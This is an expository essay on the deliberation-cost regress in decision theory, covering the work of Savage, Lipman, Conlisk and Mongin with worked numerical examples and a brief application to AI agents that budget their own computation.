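# The deliberation-cost regress and AI agents that model themselves

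## How the cost of thinking leads to a regress

The deliberation-cost regress is a problem in the theory of rational choice. Thinking before acting uses up time, money, energy or computing power, which together make up an agent's deliberation cost. A rational agent should therefore weigh how much thinking a choice deserves. But that weighing is also thinking, so it has a cost that the agent should weigh too, and so on with no obvious place to stop. Economists and philosophers have known about the problem since at least the mid-twentieth century. It is also a practical problem in computer science, where engineers build programs that choose which computations to run.

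Most economic models avoid the problem by assuming that thinking is free. The agent knows which actions are open to it and how much it values each outcome, and it picks the best action at once, however hard the calculation. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms underpin expected utility theory (the rule of choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted value), conceded in 1967 that this has odd results. In his example, a person must bet money on a remote digit of pi. Under the theory, the person has to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox". The economist Lipman quotes the passage in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991).

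Someone who knows the definition of pi can still be unsure of its billionth digit, even though the definition determines it. Uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called logical uncertainty. Lipman's model treats it much like ordinary uncertainty. The agent considers several answers possible, including some that are logically impossible, and rules out the impossible ones by computing.

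### A prize that depends on a prime number

Lipman illustrates the regress with a choice between two actions. The agent can take $100 for certain, or it can take a prize that is worth $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't yet know whether the number is prime. Lipman doesn't put a price on the thinking, so the figures that follow are only illustrative. A present-day computer can test a number of this size in seconds.

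Suppose whoever set the problem tossed a coin to decide between a prime and a composite number. The agent then has even odds, so the prize is worth $100 on average, the same as the sure payment. If the agent knew the answer, it would collect $200 half the time and take the sure $100 the other half, for an average of $150. Knowing the answer is therefore worth $50.

Now suppose that the computation costs either $10 or $90, with equal chance, and the agent does not know which. The average cost is $50, so an agent that always computes gains nothing on average. But if it could find out the cost first, it would compute only when the cost is $10. It would end up with $140 half the time and $100 the other half, an average of $120. If finding out costs $5, the average falls to $115.

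| What the agent does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Takes the $100, or the prize, without thinking | $100 |
| Computes the answer whatever the cost | $150 − $50 = $100 |
| Pays $5 to learn the cost, then computes only if it is $10 | $120 − $5 = $115 |

At the object level, the agent chooses between the $100 and the prize. One level up, it chooses whether to compute, and above that, whether to look into the cost of computing. Reasoning at these higher levels is called metareasoning. Its central quantity is the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus the computation's cost. In the example, the value of computing without checking the cost first is zero, and the value of checking the cost first is $15.

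The price of the inquiry may be uncertain instead of a known $5. Suppose it is $2 or $38 with equal chance. The average price is then $20, which equals what the inquiry brings in, so an agent that inquires without knowing the price expects $100, the same as if it had not inquired. Perhaps the agent can pay $1 to learn the price first. It then inquires only when the price is $2, and expects $108 after paying the $1. But the cost of learning the price could also be uncertain.

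At the higher levels, the agent chooses among decision procedures, which are rules or programs that lead from a problem to an action. In Lipman's definition, a procedure starts with either an action or a computation. If it starts with a computation, the agent observes the result, and the procedure specifies the next action or computation for each possible result. "Take the $100" thus counts as a procedure with no computation, and each new level adds options without removing any. Lipman's examples of options an agent might add include approximating the function instead of evaluating it, buying a book of algorithms, and learning a new programming language.

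The philosopher Thorstad, in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), constructs the same series of problems from a decision about how much to save for retirement. In problem D0, the only options are sums of money. D1 adds ways of deliberating about the sums, D2 adds ways of selecting a way of deliberating, and so on. Each problem improves on the one before it for the same reason that D1 improves on D0. Thorstad adds that this claim is about the problem an agent faces, not what the agent thinks about, so a saver can face D2 without ever having thought of it.

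### Conlisk's notation

*Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), the economist Conlisk's survey of economic models whose agents have limited powers of reasoning, gives a compact notation for the sequence. Let P be the original problem, with thought treated as free, and let F be the operation that adds to a problem the cost of solving it, so that F(P) is the original problem with its deliberation cost included. Solving F(P) also has a cost, which F(P) leaves out, so the modeller needs F(F(P)). The same step then leads to F(F(F(P))) and so on, because each new problem includes only the cost of solving the previous ones.

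To give F(P) definite content, Conlisk introduces a deliberation technology, by analogy with the production functions that economists use for factories. The agent wants to choose a quantity X so as to make a payoff Π(X) large. The perfect choice is X*, and X₀ is a rule-of-thumb choice that the agent can make for free. If the agent puts in an amount of effort T, at a cost of C per unit, it arrives at

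X(T) = G(T, X*, X₀, u),

where u is a random disturbance. The disturbance is there because an agent that could predict exactly where its deliberation would lead would have no need to deliberate. With no effort the agent stays at X₀. As effort grows, the average squared distance from X* shrinks, and with unlimited effort the agent reaches X*. Conlisk does not offer this as a picture of human thought, any more than a production function is a picture of a factory floor. It is a device for stating a trade-off.

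In F(P) the agent chooses T to make its expected net payoff, E{Π[X(T)]} − CT, as large as possible. The solution, where it lies between no effort and unlimited effort, satisfies a familiar economic condition: the cost of one more unit of deliberation equals the expected benefit of that unit, or

C = ∂E{Π[X(T)]}/∂T.

Suppose a shopkeeper is setting a price. The perfect price would earn $100, and a price that is off by x dollars earns x² dollars less. The shopkeeper's usual price is off by $6, in an unknown direction, so it earns $64. After T hours of study, the average squared error falls to 36/(1 + T), and each hour costs $4. More study is worthwhile until its marginal benefit, 36/(1 + T)² dollars per hour, falls to $4, which happens when T is 2. Two hours of study cost $8 and leave an average loss of $12, so the shopkeeper nets $80 on average, compared with $78 after one hour and $79 after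 three.

So two hours is the best amount of thinking. But to find that out, the shopkeeper would have to estimate how fast study reduces the error and then solve an equation. If this takes an hour, at the same $4, the net result drops to $76. A shopkeeper who guesses that one hour is about right, and studies for an hour, ends up with $78. Solving F(P) exactly is therefore worse than guessing once the cost of the calculation is included. Whether to guess or calculate is a question for F(F(P)).

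The same difficulty can arise for any theory that replaces a perfect choice of action with a perfect choice of procedure. Such theories suppose that people choose actions imperfectly because choosing perfectly takes too much thought. As Lipman points out, the same reason applies to choosing a procedure, and then to choosing a procedure for choosing procedures.

### Early statements

Writers on decision-making recognised parts of the problem long before anyone treated it at length. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight remarked that when deliberation costs more than it is worth, the rational thing is to be irrational. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a more general regress. He argued that if an act is intelligent only because intelligent planning came before it, then that planning must owe its intelligence to earlier planning, and so on without end. Ryle's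 regress concerns where intelligence comes from and does not involve the cost of deliberation.

Conlisk gathered the early mentions of the regress of costs, most of which are a few sentences long. Savage wrote in 1954 that it might be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but suspected that the attempt would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". In 1964 William Baumol and Richard Quandt were more optimistic. They described an "optimally imperfect decision", in which the cost of further calculation equals its expected return, and they thought this condition was easy to write down, though Conlisk notes that they did not present a model of it. Leif Johansen, in lectures on economic planning from 1977, observed that anyone who analyses how much analysis to do can face the same question about that analysis, and thought that some decision must in the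 end rest on intuition.

In 1975 Sidney Winter raised a slightly different objection. He was doubtful about "an optimization whose scope covers all considerations including its own costs", because it seemed to involve the logical difficulties of self-reference. He was describing a single problem that is part of its own subject matter, rather than a sequence of problems. The economist and philosopher Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), pointed out that this is not quite the infinite regress. Most of the literature does not distinguish the regress from the self-reference problem. As late as 1996, Conlisk could find only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail.

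### An endless hierarchy and a problem that refers to itself

Each of the infinitely many problems in the hierarchy is ordinary when taken alone. An onlooker with no deliberation cost could write down P, F(P) and F(F(P)) for the shopkeeper and solve all three. But there is always another problem, and its solution may overturn the previous one. The important question is whether the recommendations converge, meaning that the agent reaches a level beyond which going higher no longer changes them.

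An endless hierarchy is not absurd in itself, though Ryle reasoned as if it were. Mongin's counterexample is the game-theory concept of common knowledge. Two players have common knowledge of the rules when each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without limit. Game theorists accept the concept despite this endless hierarchy, and they can define it without mentioning infinity.

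In the self-referential version, the agent faces a single problem and must include the cost of solving that problem among the costs it considers. Suppose the agent with the prime number asks itself how best to handle the offer, counting everything it spends, including what it spends on this question. If considering the question costs $3 and the agent concludes that it should take the $100 without thinking, it ends up with $97. The conclusion is correct, but it implies that the agent should not have spent $3 considering the question.

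An accountant's fee shows how the two difficulties are related. Suppose a firm has $90 of other costs and its accountant charges a tenth of the final bill, including the fee. The fee and the bill depend on each other, but a fee of $10 and a bill of $100 satisfy both conditions. The firm can also find this answer by repeated calculation. A tenth of $90 is $9, which makes the bill $99. A tenth of $99 is $9.90, which makes the bill $99.90, and later rounds approach $100. If the accountant instead charges an amount equal to the whole final bill, the rounds give $180, $270, $360 and so on. No consistent bill exists in this case, because no finite sum equals itself plus $90.

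The $100 bill is a fixed point, a result that stays the same when put back into the calculation that produced it. Lipman restates the regress as a search for a similar fixed point. Let U take a set of options and return the agent's uncertainty about them, and let D take that uncertainty and return the agent's options for reducing it. A fixed point is a set of options O such that O = D(U(O)). This set already contains every way of thinking about its own members, so a further level adds no new options.

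In the accountant's case, the rounds converge to the fixed point whenever one exists, but Conlisk doubts that the sequence P, F(P), F(F(P)) will often converge in deliberation. He adds that even if it does, the limit might not match any problem a real decision maker has. Mongin therefore tests the principle of choice itself. A principle is reflectively coherent, in a particular application, if it gives the same verdict whether the agent applies it to the outside circumstances alone or also counts how it applied the principle as one of those circumstances. The agent that paid $3 to learn that it should not think fails this test.

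An AI agent that budgets its own computation faces both difficulties, and more literally than a person does, since its operator can meter what it uses. Suppose an agent built on a language model has to fix a bug in a program. It can propose a fix at once, reason at length first, or run tests, and each option uses tokens, the fragments of text that such models read and write. Forecasting how much reasoning the bug deserves would also use tokens, as would checking whether the forecast is worth making, and this creates the hierarchy. The self-reference arises because the model that makes the forecast is often the model that will do the work, on the same budget. A forecast of total token use must then include the tokens used by the forecast itself. Making the forecast may also change the reasoning that follows, and therefore the total the agent was trying to predict. The agent needs a self-model,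 a representation of its own abilities, token use and future behaviour, while being part of the world that it models.

### Three answers

According to Thorstad, a solution to the regress should identify the decision problem that an agent with limited powers actually faces, and show that this problem, at least typically, contains a rational option. It should also make it plausible that the agent faces that problem, and this gets harder as more levels are added.

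Mongin argues for a version of the view that the regress is fatal to optimization as an account of rationality, using a model of a firm in which each level of calculation can overturn the one below. Another view is that theorists can close the regress. Lipman proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that the expanding sets of options reach a fixed point if the sequence continues far enough.

According to the third answer, the regress need not start, because an agent can follow a good procedure without first calculating which procedure to follow. Weatherson's *Ties* (2024) describes a shopper, David, who does roughly this. He takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is leaking or badly dented, but he checks the date on the milk and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. In the story he never calculates how much care each item deserves, yet he takes more care over the eggs than the chickpeas.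 Weatherson argues that choosing has computational, emotional and investigative costs, and that it can be rational to accept a slightly worse expected outcome to reduce them.

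## The case that the regress defeats optimization

The economist Herbert Simon argued that a person can be rational without optimizing, for example by satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. But he still counted optimizing as one way of being rational. Mongin calls this the conciliatory account and rejects it, arguing that optimizing is sometimes positively irrational. An agent that optimizes, and then counts the resources that optimizing used, can find that it should have proceeded differently, and the same can happen at every higher level of deliberation.

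### Ryle's regress and Mongin's reply

Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the doctrine that an intelligent act is always two acts, a piece of theory and then a piece of practice. If it were true, a chef would have to silently recite a recipe before cooking from it, and a chess player would have to go over the rules and tactical maxims before making a good move.

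Ryle found a regress at two points in the intellectualist view. First, a hero about to rescue a drowning man has to think of a relevant maxim rather than a cooking recipe. People can do this sensibly or foolishly, so on this view the hero must first reflect on how best to reflect. The regress arises again when the hero applies the maxim. Maxims are general, so someone has to fit them to the case at hand, and a soldier does not become a shrewd commander merely by endorsing Clausewitz's principles of strategy. Ryle concluded that nobody could ever begin if the intellectualist view were true.

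Mongin thinks this argument is too broad. Every existing theory of rational choice has some internal process that guides the choice, so the argument would count against satisficing as much as against optimizing. He also denies that an infinite regress is enough to refute a theory, and gives two examples from game theory, common knowledge and rationalizability. One player's strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some strategy of the other player, which is itself a best reply to some strategy of the first player, and so on, possibly without end. Both concepts have equivalent definitions that do not mention infinity.

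These examples do not fully answer Ryle. They involve chains of conditions, which can all hold at once, but he described a chain of acts, each of which must finish before the next can start. If each act takes at least some minimum time, nobody can complete an endless series of them. But this is a problem only for theories that require the agent to perform every act in the chain. Economists can add levels to a model without requiring this, so their regress needs a different test.

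Mongin proposes judging a regress by whether it converges. It is harmless if the decisions settle at some level, and vicious if they never do. Whether they settle depends on the details of the case, so no regress argument can refute a whole class of theories at once. Mongin also mentions a looser test, which he finds less plausible, where the decisions, or the utility they bring, only have to approach a limit.

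### A model with a cost at every level

Mongin adapted his model from a more abstract framework that he and the economist Bernard Walliser published in 1988. The world can be in any of a finite number of states, at least two, and the agent has a finite number of possible decisions. The function U(e, d) gives the utility of decision d in state e. A first-level rule r₁ specifies a decision r₁(e) for each state e. Ordinary optimization looks for the rule, here called b₁, that specifies the best decision in every state:

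U(e, b₁(e)) = the maximum of U(e, d) over all decisions d.

In Mongin's application the agent is a firm, the state is the wage, the decision is how much to produce, and utility is profit. Somebody has to work out the right level of production, so the firm employs programmers, whom it pays the same wage as its other workers. The profit function U leaves out their pay. Let C₁(e, r₁) be the cost of rule r₁ in state e. A firm that counts this cost should look for the first-level rule that maximizes

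U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁).

The best first-level rule by this standard may differ from one state to another, so a second-level rule specifies a first-level rule for each state. The best second-level rule, b₂, selects the first-level rule b₂(e) in state e. That rule may differ from b₁ and may even lead to a different decision in state e.

Working out a second-level rule also has a cost, which enters the calculation only at level 3. Mongin assumes a set of rules and a cost function Cₙ for every level n, and the calculation at each level leaves out its own cost. The regress converges in state e if, from some level n onward, the rule one level up always selects the rule below it, so that bₙ₊₁(e) = bₙ.

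*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the same regress for artificial agents that weigh the cost of evaluating a policy, which is a plan for what to do in each situation. The paper treats the regress as one reason metareasoning cannot fully model an agent with limited resources. Mongin goes further and gives a condition under which the sequence never settles.

### The proof that the rules never settle

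The condition is that if rule r has more distinct outputs than rule r′ at the same level n, then r costs more in every state e, so Cₙ(e, r) > Cₙ(e, r′). Constant rules, which have the same output in every state, therefore cost the least. Mongin adds "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal). Suppose first that all constant rules at a given level cost the same. Then either b₁ is constant or the regress does not converge in any state.

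Mongin's proof takes a few lines. With the intermediate steps filled in, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose that b₁ is not constant, and pick any state e. The utility of a first-level rule in state e depends only on its output in that state. Whatever the rule specifies for other states makes no difference.
2. Take any first-level rule that is not constant. A constant rule with the same output in state e brings the same utility there and costs less. So the best first-level rule in state e, after costs, is a constant rule.
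3. All constant rules cost the same, so the best of them is the one whose output is the best decision in state e. This is the rule "always b₁(e)". It is therefore b₂(e), and it differs from b₁, which is not constant.
4. Because b₁ has different outputs in different states, b₂ selects different constant rules in different states. So b₂ is not constant either.
5. The same reasoning applies to b₂ at level 3, to b₃ at level 4, and so on. No level ever leads back to the rule below it.

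If b₁ is constant, however, no rule takes less computation. Level 2 therefore selects b₁ again, and the regress ends.

### Two wages and two levels of output

Suppose that a firm can make either 10 or 20 units, which it sells for $10 each. It needs 5 hours of labour to make 10 units and 15 hours to make 20. The wage is either $5 or $12 an hour. Before programming costs, the firm's profits are:

| | 10 units | 20 units |
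|---|---|---|
| Wage of $5 | $75 | $125 |
| Wage of $12 | $40 | $20 |

The best first-level rule, called the matching rule here, is to make 20 units when the wage is $5 and 10 units when it is $12. Suppose the programmers need one hour for each distinct output in a rule. At the $5 wage, the matching rule costs $10 and leaves $115, while the rule "always 20" costs $5 and leaves $120. At the $12 wage, the matching rule costs $24 and leaves $16, while "always 10" costs $12 and leaves $28. So at level 2 the firm does better with "always 20" when the wage is low and "always 10" when it is high.

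But this is itself a rule with two distinct outputs, each a first-level rule. If second-level programming also takes an hour for each output, it costs $10 at the $5 wage and reduces the $120 to $110. The simpler second-level rule "whatever the wage, use 'always 20'" costs $5 and leaves $115. At the $12 wage, the two rules leave $4 and $16. The third level therefore replaces the second-level rule, just as the second level replaced the matching rule.

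| Level | Best choice at $5 | Profit | Best choice at $12 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 units | $125 | 10 units | $40 |
| 2 | "Always 20" | $120 | "Always 10" | $28 |
| 3 | "Whatever the wage, use 'always 20'" | $115 | "Whatever the wage, use 'always 10'" | $16 |

The firm has four possible rules at the first level, 16 at the second, 256 at the third and 65,536 at the fourth. At every level, the firm can reach the same output more cheaply than with the best rule from the level below.

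### Whether the action changes

In this example, the firm makes 20 units when the wage is $5 and 10 units when it is $12 at every level, and only the rule that leads to the output differs. The same is true whenever all constant rules at a level cost the same, because "always b₁(e)" leads to b₁(e) in state e, and so does every rule that replaces it.

This greatly weakens the non-convergence result. A firm that stopped at level 1 and used the matching rule would produce the right amount and waste one hour of programming, which costs $5 or $12 depending on the wage. By the looser test, applied to outputs, the regress converges at level 1. Profits can converge too. If each level of programming cost half as much as the one below, the total cost at the $12 wage would approach $24 and profit would approach $16, even though the rules would never stop changing.

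Thorstad describes a type of argument that relies on this kind of agreement. It holds that if every problem above some level eventually leads the agent to the same basic action, then that action must be the result of rational deliberation. In the example, this would make 20 units the rational output at the $5 wage. Thorstad also interprets Mongin's result as showing that a solution exists only when the agent's procedure is constant, and he objects that constant procedures are typically irrational because they ignore evidence. But the firm adopts "always 20" because the wage is $5, so its choice of rule takes the wage into account even though the rule itself does not.

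The proof depends on the firm already knowing the wage when it picks a rule at each level, so it never needs a rule that would also work at another wage. Suppose the firm has to pick a first-level rule before it learns the wage, and that the two wages are equally likely. The matching rule is then the best choice, bringing in $65.50 on average after programming costs, compared with $64 for "always 20" and $49 for "always 10". If the firm doesn't know the wage at the higher levels either, it has no reason to replace the rule there.

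The output can change if constant rules differ in cost. Suppose that "always 20" takes 12 hours to program, because the larger output needs a complicated schedule, while "always 10" still takes one hour and any rule with both outputs takes 13. At the $5 wage, "always 20" leaves $65 and "always 10" leaves $70, so level 2 changes the firm's output from 20 units to 10. But "always 10" is also the best rule at the $12 wage, so b₂ selects it at both wages and is constant. If second-level programming costs the same as before, level 3 leads back to b₂ and the regress converges, even though b₁ is not constant and rules with more outputs still cost more.

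Mongin's result depends on the qualification "ceteris paribus". If constant rules cost the same, the regress fails to converge but the action never changes. If their costs differ, the action may change, but the proof no longer rules out convergence.

The best action can in principle keep flipping forever. Before programming costs, 20 units beats 10 by $50 at the $5 wage. If first-level costs are $60 higher for 20 units, 10 units leads by $10. If second-level costs are $20 higher for 10 units, 20 units leads again by $10, and adding $20 at each further level to the cost of whichever output is ahead would reverse the choice every time. The choice keeps reversing only if the costs at each new level favour whichever output is behind and the differences do not shrink toward zero. Mongin mentions that other equally simple assumptions would also prevent convergence in at least some states, but he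 does not spell them out.

Mongin notes a limitation of his result. In the model, one variable, the wage, drives the costs at every level, as it would if the firm used the same programmers for each new calculation. The model would still apply if the firm employed a different kind of programmer at each level, provided their wages rose and fell in fixed proportion. But if the wage did not influence the costs at all levels at once, Mongin writes, the regress would "completely change in character". His result therefore applies to a particular family of problems.

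The model also leaves out some difficulties that would make optimizing harder. It includes the cost of calculating the answer to a well-defined problem, but not the cost of gathering the information needed to define it. If the model included information costs, the firm would have to discover the cost function at each level as well as find the best rule. At a higher level, the firm might also prefer a different method, such as satisficing, and at a still higher level it might replace that too. Mongin considers this kind of instability much harder to analyse.

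### Reflective coherence

The model is meant to show that optimization can be reflectively incoherent, meaning that its verdict can change when the agent counts its own optimizing among the circumstances. Mongin derives the demand for coherence from the more general demand that people check their principles against the way they apply them. In ethics, the general demand rules out imposing tolerance by killing the intolerant. He argues that in the theory of choice, incoherence in a particular case is a good reason to give up the principle, at least in that case.

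The firm's use of optimization is incoherent if the conclusion is a rule. The firm chooses the matching rule when it considers only the wage, but "always 20" or "always 10" when it also counts the cost of programming. If the conclusion is a quantity to produce, both applications give the same quantity, so there is no incoherence. Mongin's definition requires that the principle lead to "the same conclusions" but does not specify whether these are rules or quantities.

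Mongin considers three defences of optimization that he has heard from economists and philosophers. One is that reflective coherence is irrelevant. He accepts that it may be irrelevant to a theorist who only wants to predict behaviour, and suggests that this is why Simon never discussed the regress. But a theorist who maintains that optimizing is rational is making a claim about how people ought to choose, and so must ask whether optimizing is a good way to choose. This reply works against theorists who call optimizing rational, but it leaves economists free to use optimization for other reasons. Mongin lists several, including its mathematical simplicity, its generality and the new ideas it has suggested.

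Other defenders say the question is relevant but nobody can settle it, because people reason only to a finite depth. Past some level, they may not even be able to define the options or their costs. Mongin replies that the levels need not be stages that a person actually goes through. Even if they are, each might take less time than the one before, so infinitely many could fit into a finite period. This is hard to believe of a brain or a computer, in which every step of reasoning takes some minimum time. Mongin also points out that these defenders accept that the case for optimization depends on its coherence, so if nobody can establish its coherence, nobody can establish their case either.

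His better reply concerns the theorist instead of the agent. Suppose an economist says that people optimize up to level n and no further. If this means they do something else above level n, the theory is no longer fully a theory of optimization. If it means they optimize unknowingly above level n, the economist has to assume that costs exist at those levels too, and the regress reappears in the theory. This dilemma is a serious problem for an economist who thinks that all behaviour is optimizing, but only a minor one for an economist who accepts that people optimize at some levels and follow habits at others.

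The remaining defence of optimization is that the regress affects every principle of choice equally, so it gives no reason to prefer another. Mongin first answers that this would only make the alternatives as unjustified as optimization. He then describes a routine that converges by design and so avoids the problem. The agent optimizes up to a chosen level and keeps its existing rule at every level above that. In the example, a firm that followed this routine from level 1 would keep the matching rule, which would cost it $5 or $12 more than necessary.

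The routine shows that principles of choice can differ in whether they converge. It also shows that convergence is easy to obtain and doesn't count for much alone, because an agent that had settled on a terrible rule would also converge. Mongin concedes that such routines may be "grossly inefficient" and treats efficiency as a separate matter. A principle that fails to converge may therefore still be better for the agent than one that converges, and a defender of optimization could reasonably ask why coherence should matter more than results.

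Mongin concludes that optimizing is sometimes irrational. He presents the regress as an argument rather than an impossibility theorem, and says it is effective if the burden of proof falls on those who think optimizing is always rational. Lipman, who found Mongin and Walliser's work only after finishing his own paper, took a different approach and concluded that theorists can close the regress.

### Conlisk's four ways to close a model

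Conlisk asks a slightly different question, which is whether optimization can be the ultimate basis for every model of behaviour. To close a model, an economist has to state how the agent arrives at its choice. Conlisk distinguishes four ways of doing this. The economist can model either P, the original problem, or F(P), the same problem with its deliberation cost included. In each case the agent can either optimize or follow an adaptive rule, which is a simple way of responding to experience. A shopkeeper who is setting a price could be an example of any of the four:

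| | The agent optimizes | The agent follows an adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Problem P | Finds the perfect price | Keeps the usual price and lowers it if sales fall |
| Problem F(P) | Studies the market for exactly the best number of hours | Studies for an hour, and for longer next time if the price turns out badly |

When Conlisk wrote in 1996, the great majority of economic models had agents that optimize in P. Most models of limited rationality gave the agent an adaptive rule for P and did not treat deliberation cost explicitly. Very few models of any kind dealt with F(P), and those few often assumed that the agent chooses the best amount of deliberation.

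Conlisk finds this assumption hard to justify. F(P) is often more complicated than P, so an agent that cannot find the best solution to P is unlikely to find the best solution to F(P). Adding the cost of solving F(P) only restarts the regress.

The assumption might be defensible as a description of where learning ends up. An agent that adjusts its effort from one problem to the next could gradually arrive at the best amount. This requires a series of problems that stay difficult enough for deliberation cost to matter. The best amount of effort must also be the same for all of them, so that there is a fixed target to learn, and the agent must actually reach it. Conlisk calls these conditions delicate and thinks economists may have to defend the assumption simply as a convenience. He still considers it a large improvement on ignoring deliberation cost. A shopkeeper who puts in exactly the right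 amount of effort still sets a price through a mixture of rule of thumb, deliberation and chance, so it may not be the perfect price.

Conlisk concludes that modellers seem to need some principle other than optimization, such as learning or adaptation, to end the regress. An optimization problem that leaves out the cost of its own solution cannot explain how the agent came to solve it. A modeller can add another level that includes this cost, but the new level leaves out the cost of its own solution too. This argument does not need Mongin's assumption that rules with more outputs cost more, but it rests on Conlisk's doubts about convergence, for which he offers no proof.

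The argument is also about explanation, and a behaviour can be optimal even if optimization doesn't explain it. A shopkeeper may have learned by trial and error to stop studying after two hours, and two hours may be exactly right. Optimization would then not explain why the shopkeeper stops, even though the shopkeeper could not do better by stopping at another time.

For practical work, Conlisk advises economists to model only P and F(P), at least at first. Finding the perfect decision (P) and deciding how much effort to spend approximating it (F(P)) are sensible problems to study in behaviour. The next problem, how much effort to spend on deciding how much effort to spend, seems to him "overly convoluted", and the later ones more so. His advice is safest when solving F(P) takes little effort compared with the gain from solving it. For the shopkeeper who calculated how long to study, the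 effort of calculating outweighed the gain over a guess, and a model that stopped at F(P) would have missed this.

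## The case that the regress can be closed

When Savage raised the problem of the remote digit of pi in 1967, he suspected that any solution would lead to a paradox, but he could not prove it. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probabilities*, that the difficulty arises wherever one fact follows logically from others. According to Lipman, Hacking's reply seems to have been the first to discuss a way out, which is to let an agent treat logical impossibilities as possible until it has ruled them out. Lipman's 1991 model builds on that idea.

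### Treating the impossible as possible

Economists usually describe uncertainty with a set of states, each of which is a complete and consistent description of how the world might be. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state the agent considers possible. Whatever follows logically from the agent's knowledge also holds in all of those states, so the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience.

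Lipman (1999) illustrates the problem in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* with a choice between $100 and a box. According to a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1. Then no consistent state contains an empty box, so the standard theory treats the box as a certain $200 and predicts that any rational person will take it at once, although hardly anybody knows the digit.

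To represent the person's doubt, the theorist has to add a state in which the digit is 1, even though that state contradicts arithmetic. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called such states "impossible possible worlds". The person rules out the impossible state by calculating the digit, much as they would rule out a state by opening the box.

### From actions to procedures

The prime-number example shows how Lipman builds his sequence. The agent starts with two actions, taking the $100 or taking the prize, and two states, one where the number is prime and one where it is composite. A computation is a function from states to outputs. A primality test, for instance, gives "prime" in the first state and "composite" in the second. The test makes new procedures available, such as taking the prize only if the number is composite.

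These procedures add uncertainty, because the test may cost $10 or $90. The modeller therefore splits each state in two, one for each cost, which makes four states. The larger set of states allows new computations whose outputs depend on the cost, and these computations make new procedures possible.

| Level | Options added | New uncertainty | States so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the $100, or take the prize | Is the number prime? | 2 |
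| 1 | Run the test, then choose | Does the test cost $10 or $90? | 4 |
| 2 | Find out the cost of the test, then decide whether to run it | Does finding out cost $2 or $38? | 8 |

Lipman makes two assumptions about how the sequence grows. The first is that adding options never changes how the agent perceives the existing ones, so taking the $100 is still worth $100 at every level. The second is that the uncertainty grows whenever the options do. He could have closed the regress easily by assuming that the uncertainty runs out at some level, but he considers this assumption far too strong, because the uncertainty represents the limits of the agent's rationality.

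At a fixed point, the states describe all of the agent's uncertainty about its options, and the options already include every way of reducing that uncertainty. A perfectly rational agent reaches a fixed point trivially because it has no uncertainty to reduce, and so does an agent that cannot compute, because it has no way to reduce its uncertainty. Lipman asked whether a fixed point also exists for an agent that has uncertainty it can reduce.

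### Why each computation needs a limit

No such fixed point exists if every function of the states counts as a computation. Lipman's argument resembles the mathematician Georg Cantor's proof that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. A set of two states, for example, has four subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set. For each subset of the states, some function gives "yes" in those states and "no" in the others. The agent therefore has at least as many possible computations as there are subsets, and each computation gives it at least one procedure. So there are always more options than states, and Lipman concludes that the states cannot capture all the uncertainty about the options.

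The last step relies on the assumption that new options always bring new uncertainty, because a single coin toss can determine the value of any number of options. Each time the modeller adds a level, new functions that depend on that level become available. Combining infinitely many levels also adds new functions, which depend on all of those levels at once. The set of options therefore never stops growing, and Savage's suspicion of a paradox was correct for this version of the theory.

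Lipman avoids the problem by limiting how many levels one computation can depend on. If the limit were two, a single computation could reveal whether the number is prime and the test takes little effort, but the agent would need another computation to learn how much effort finding that out takes. The limit applies to each computation separately, so a procedure can still combine many of them. The limit can also be an enormous infinite number, so Lipman doesn't consider it very restrictive. He also describes a looser limit, but under it the collection of options may be too large to count as a set in standard mathematics.

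### A procedure that uses every level

Even with this limit, going through levels 0, 1, 2 and so on may not reach a fixed point. If the modeller gathers the options from all the finite levels into one collection, the combined states fully describe the agent's uncertainty about each option, because each comes from some finite level. But the collection doesn't contain every procedure that the combined states allow.

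One missing procedure runs a computation about level 0, then one about level 1, then level 2, and so on without end. No finite level contains this procedure, because a procedure at any level can use only computations about lower levels. Combining all the finite levels does not add it either, since the combination contains only procedures that were already in one of them.

This procedure never arrives at an action. Lipman allows endless procedures partly because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so an agent may not know which of its procedures are endless. Excluding them would still leave some procedures outside every finite level. For example, if a computation can output any whole number, a procedure could compute a number n, run a computation about level n, and then choose an action. It always stops after two computations, but no finite level contains it,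 because n can be as large as you like.

The finite levels are enough if three conditions hold:

- Each computation has only finitely many possible outputs.
- Each procedure has a maximum number of steps.
- Each computation depends on no more than some finite number of levels.

Under these conditions, a procedure written out in full, with a branch for every possible output, contains finitely many computations. Together they depend on finitely many levels, so the procedure is already available one level above the highest of them.

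A real computer with a deadline meets all three conditions. Its memory limits the possible outputs of an operation and how much data the operation can use. Each operation takes some minimum time, so the deadline limits the number of steps.

For a particular computer, the sequence should end even sooner. A fixed memory has room for only finitely many programs, so a set of options drawn from them must stop growing at some finite level. Lipman's model does not include this restriction, because it makes every function within his limits available to the agent, whether or not the agent could store a program for it. But even one kilobyte of memory can be filled in 2^8192 ways, a number with 2,467 digits, so no computer could compare all the possible programs one by one.

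### Continuing past the finite levels

Without the three conditions, Lipman continues the sequence beyond the finite levels using the ordinal numbers, which extend counting past infinity. The ordinal ω (omega) comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Then ω + ω comes after all of those, and the ordinals continue from there. Mathematicians call such a sequence transfinite.

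At stage ω, the modeller collects all the finite levels. Stage ω + 1 adds the procedures that draw on all of them, including the endless procedure and the one that computes n. These procedures bring new uncertainty, which allows further procedures at stage ω + 2.

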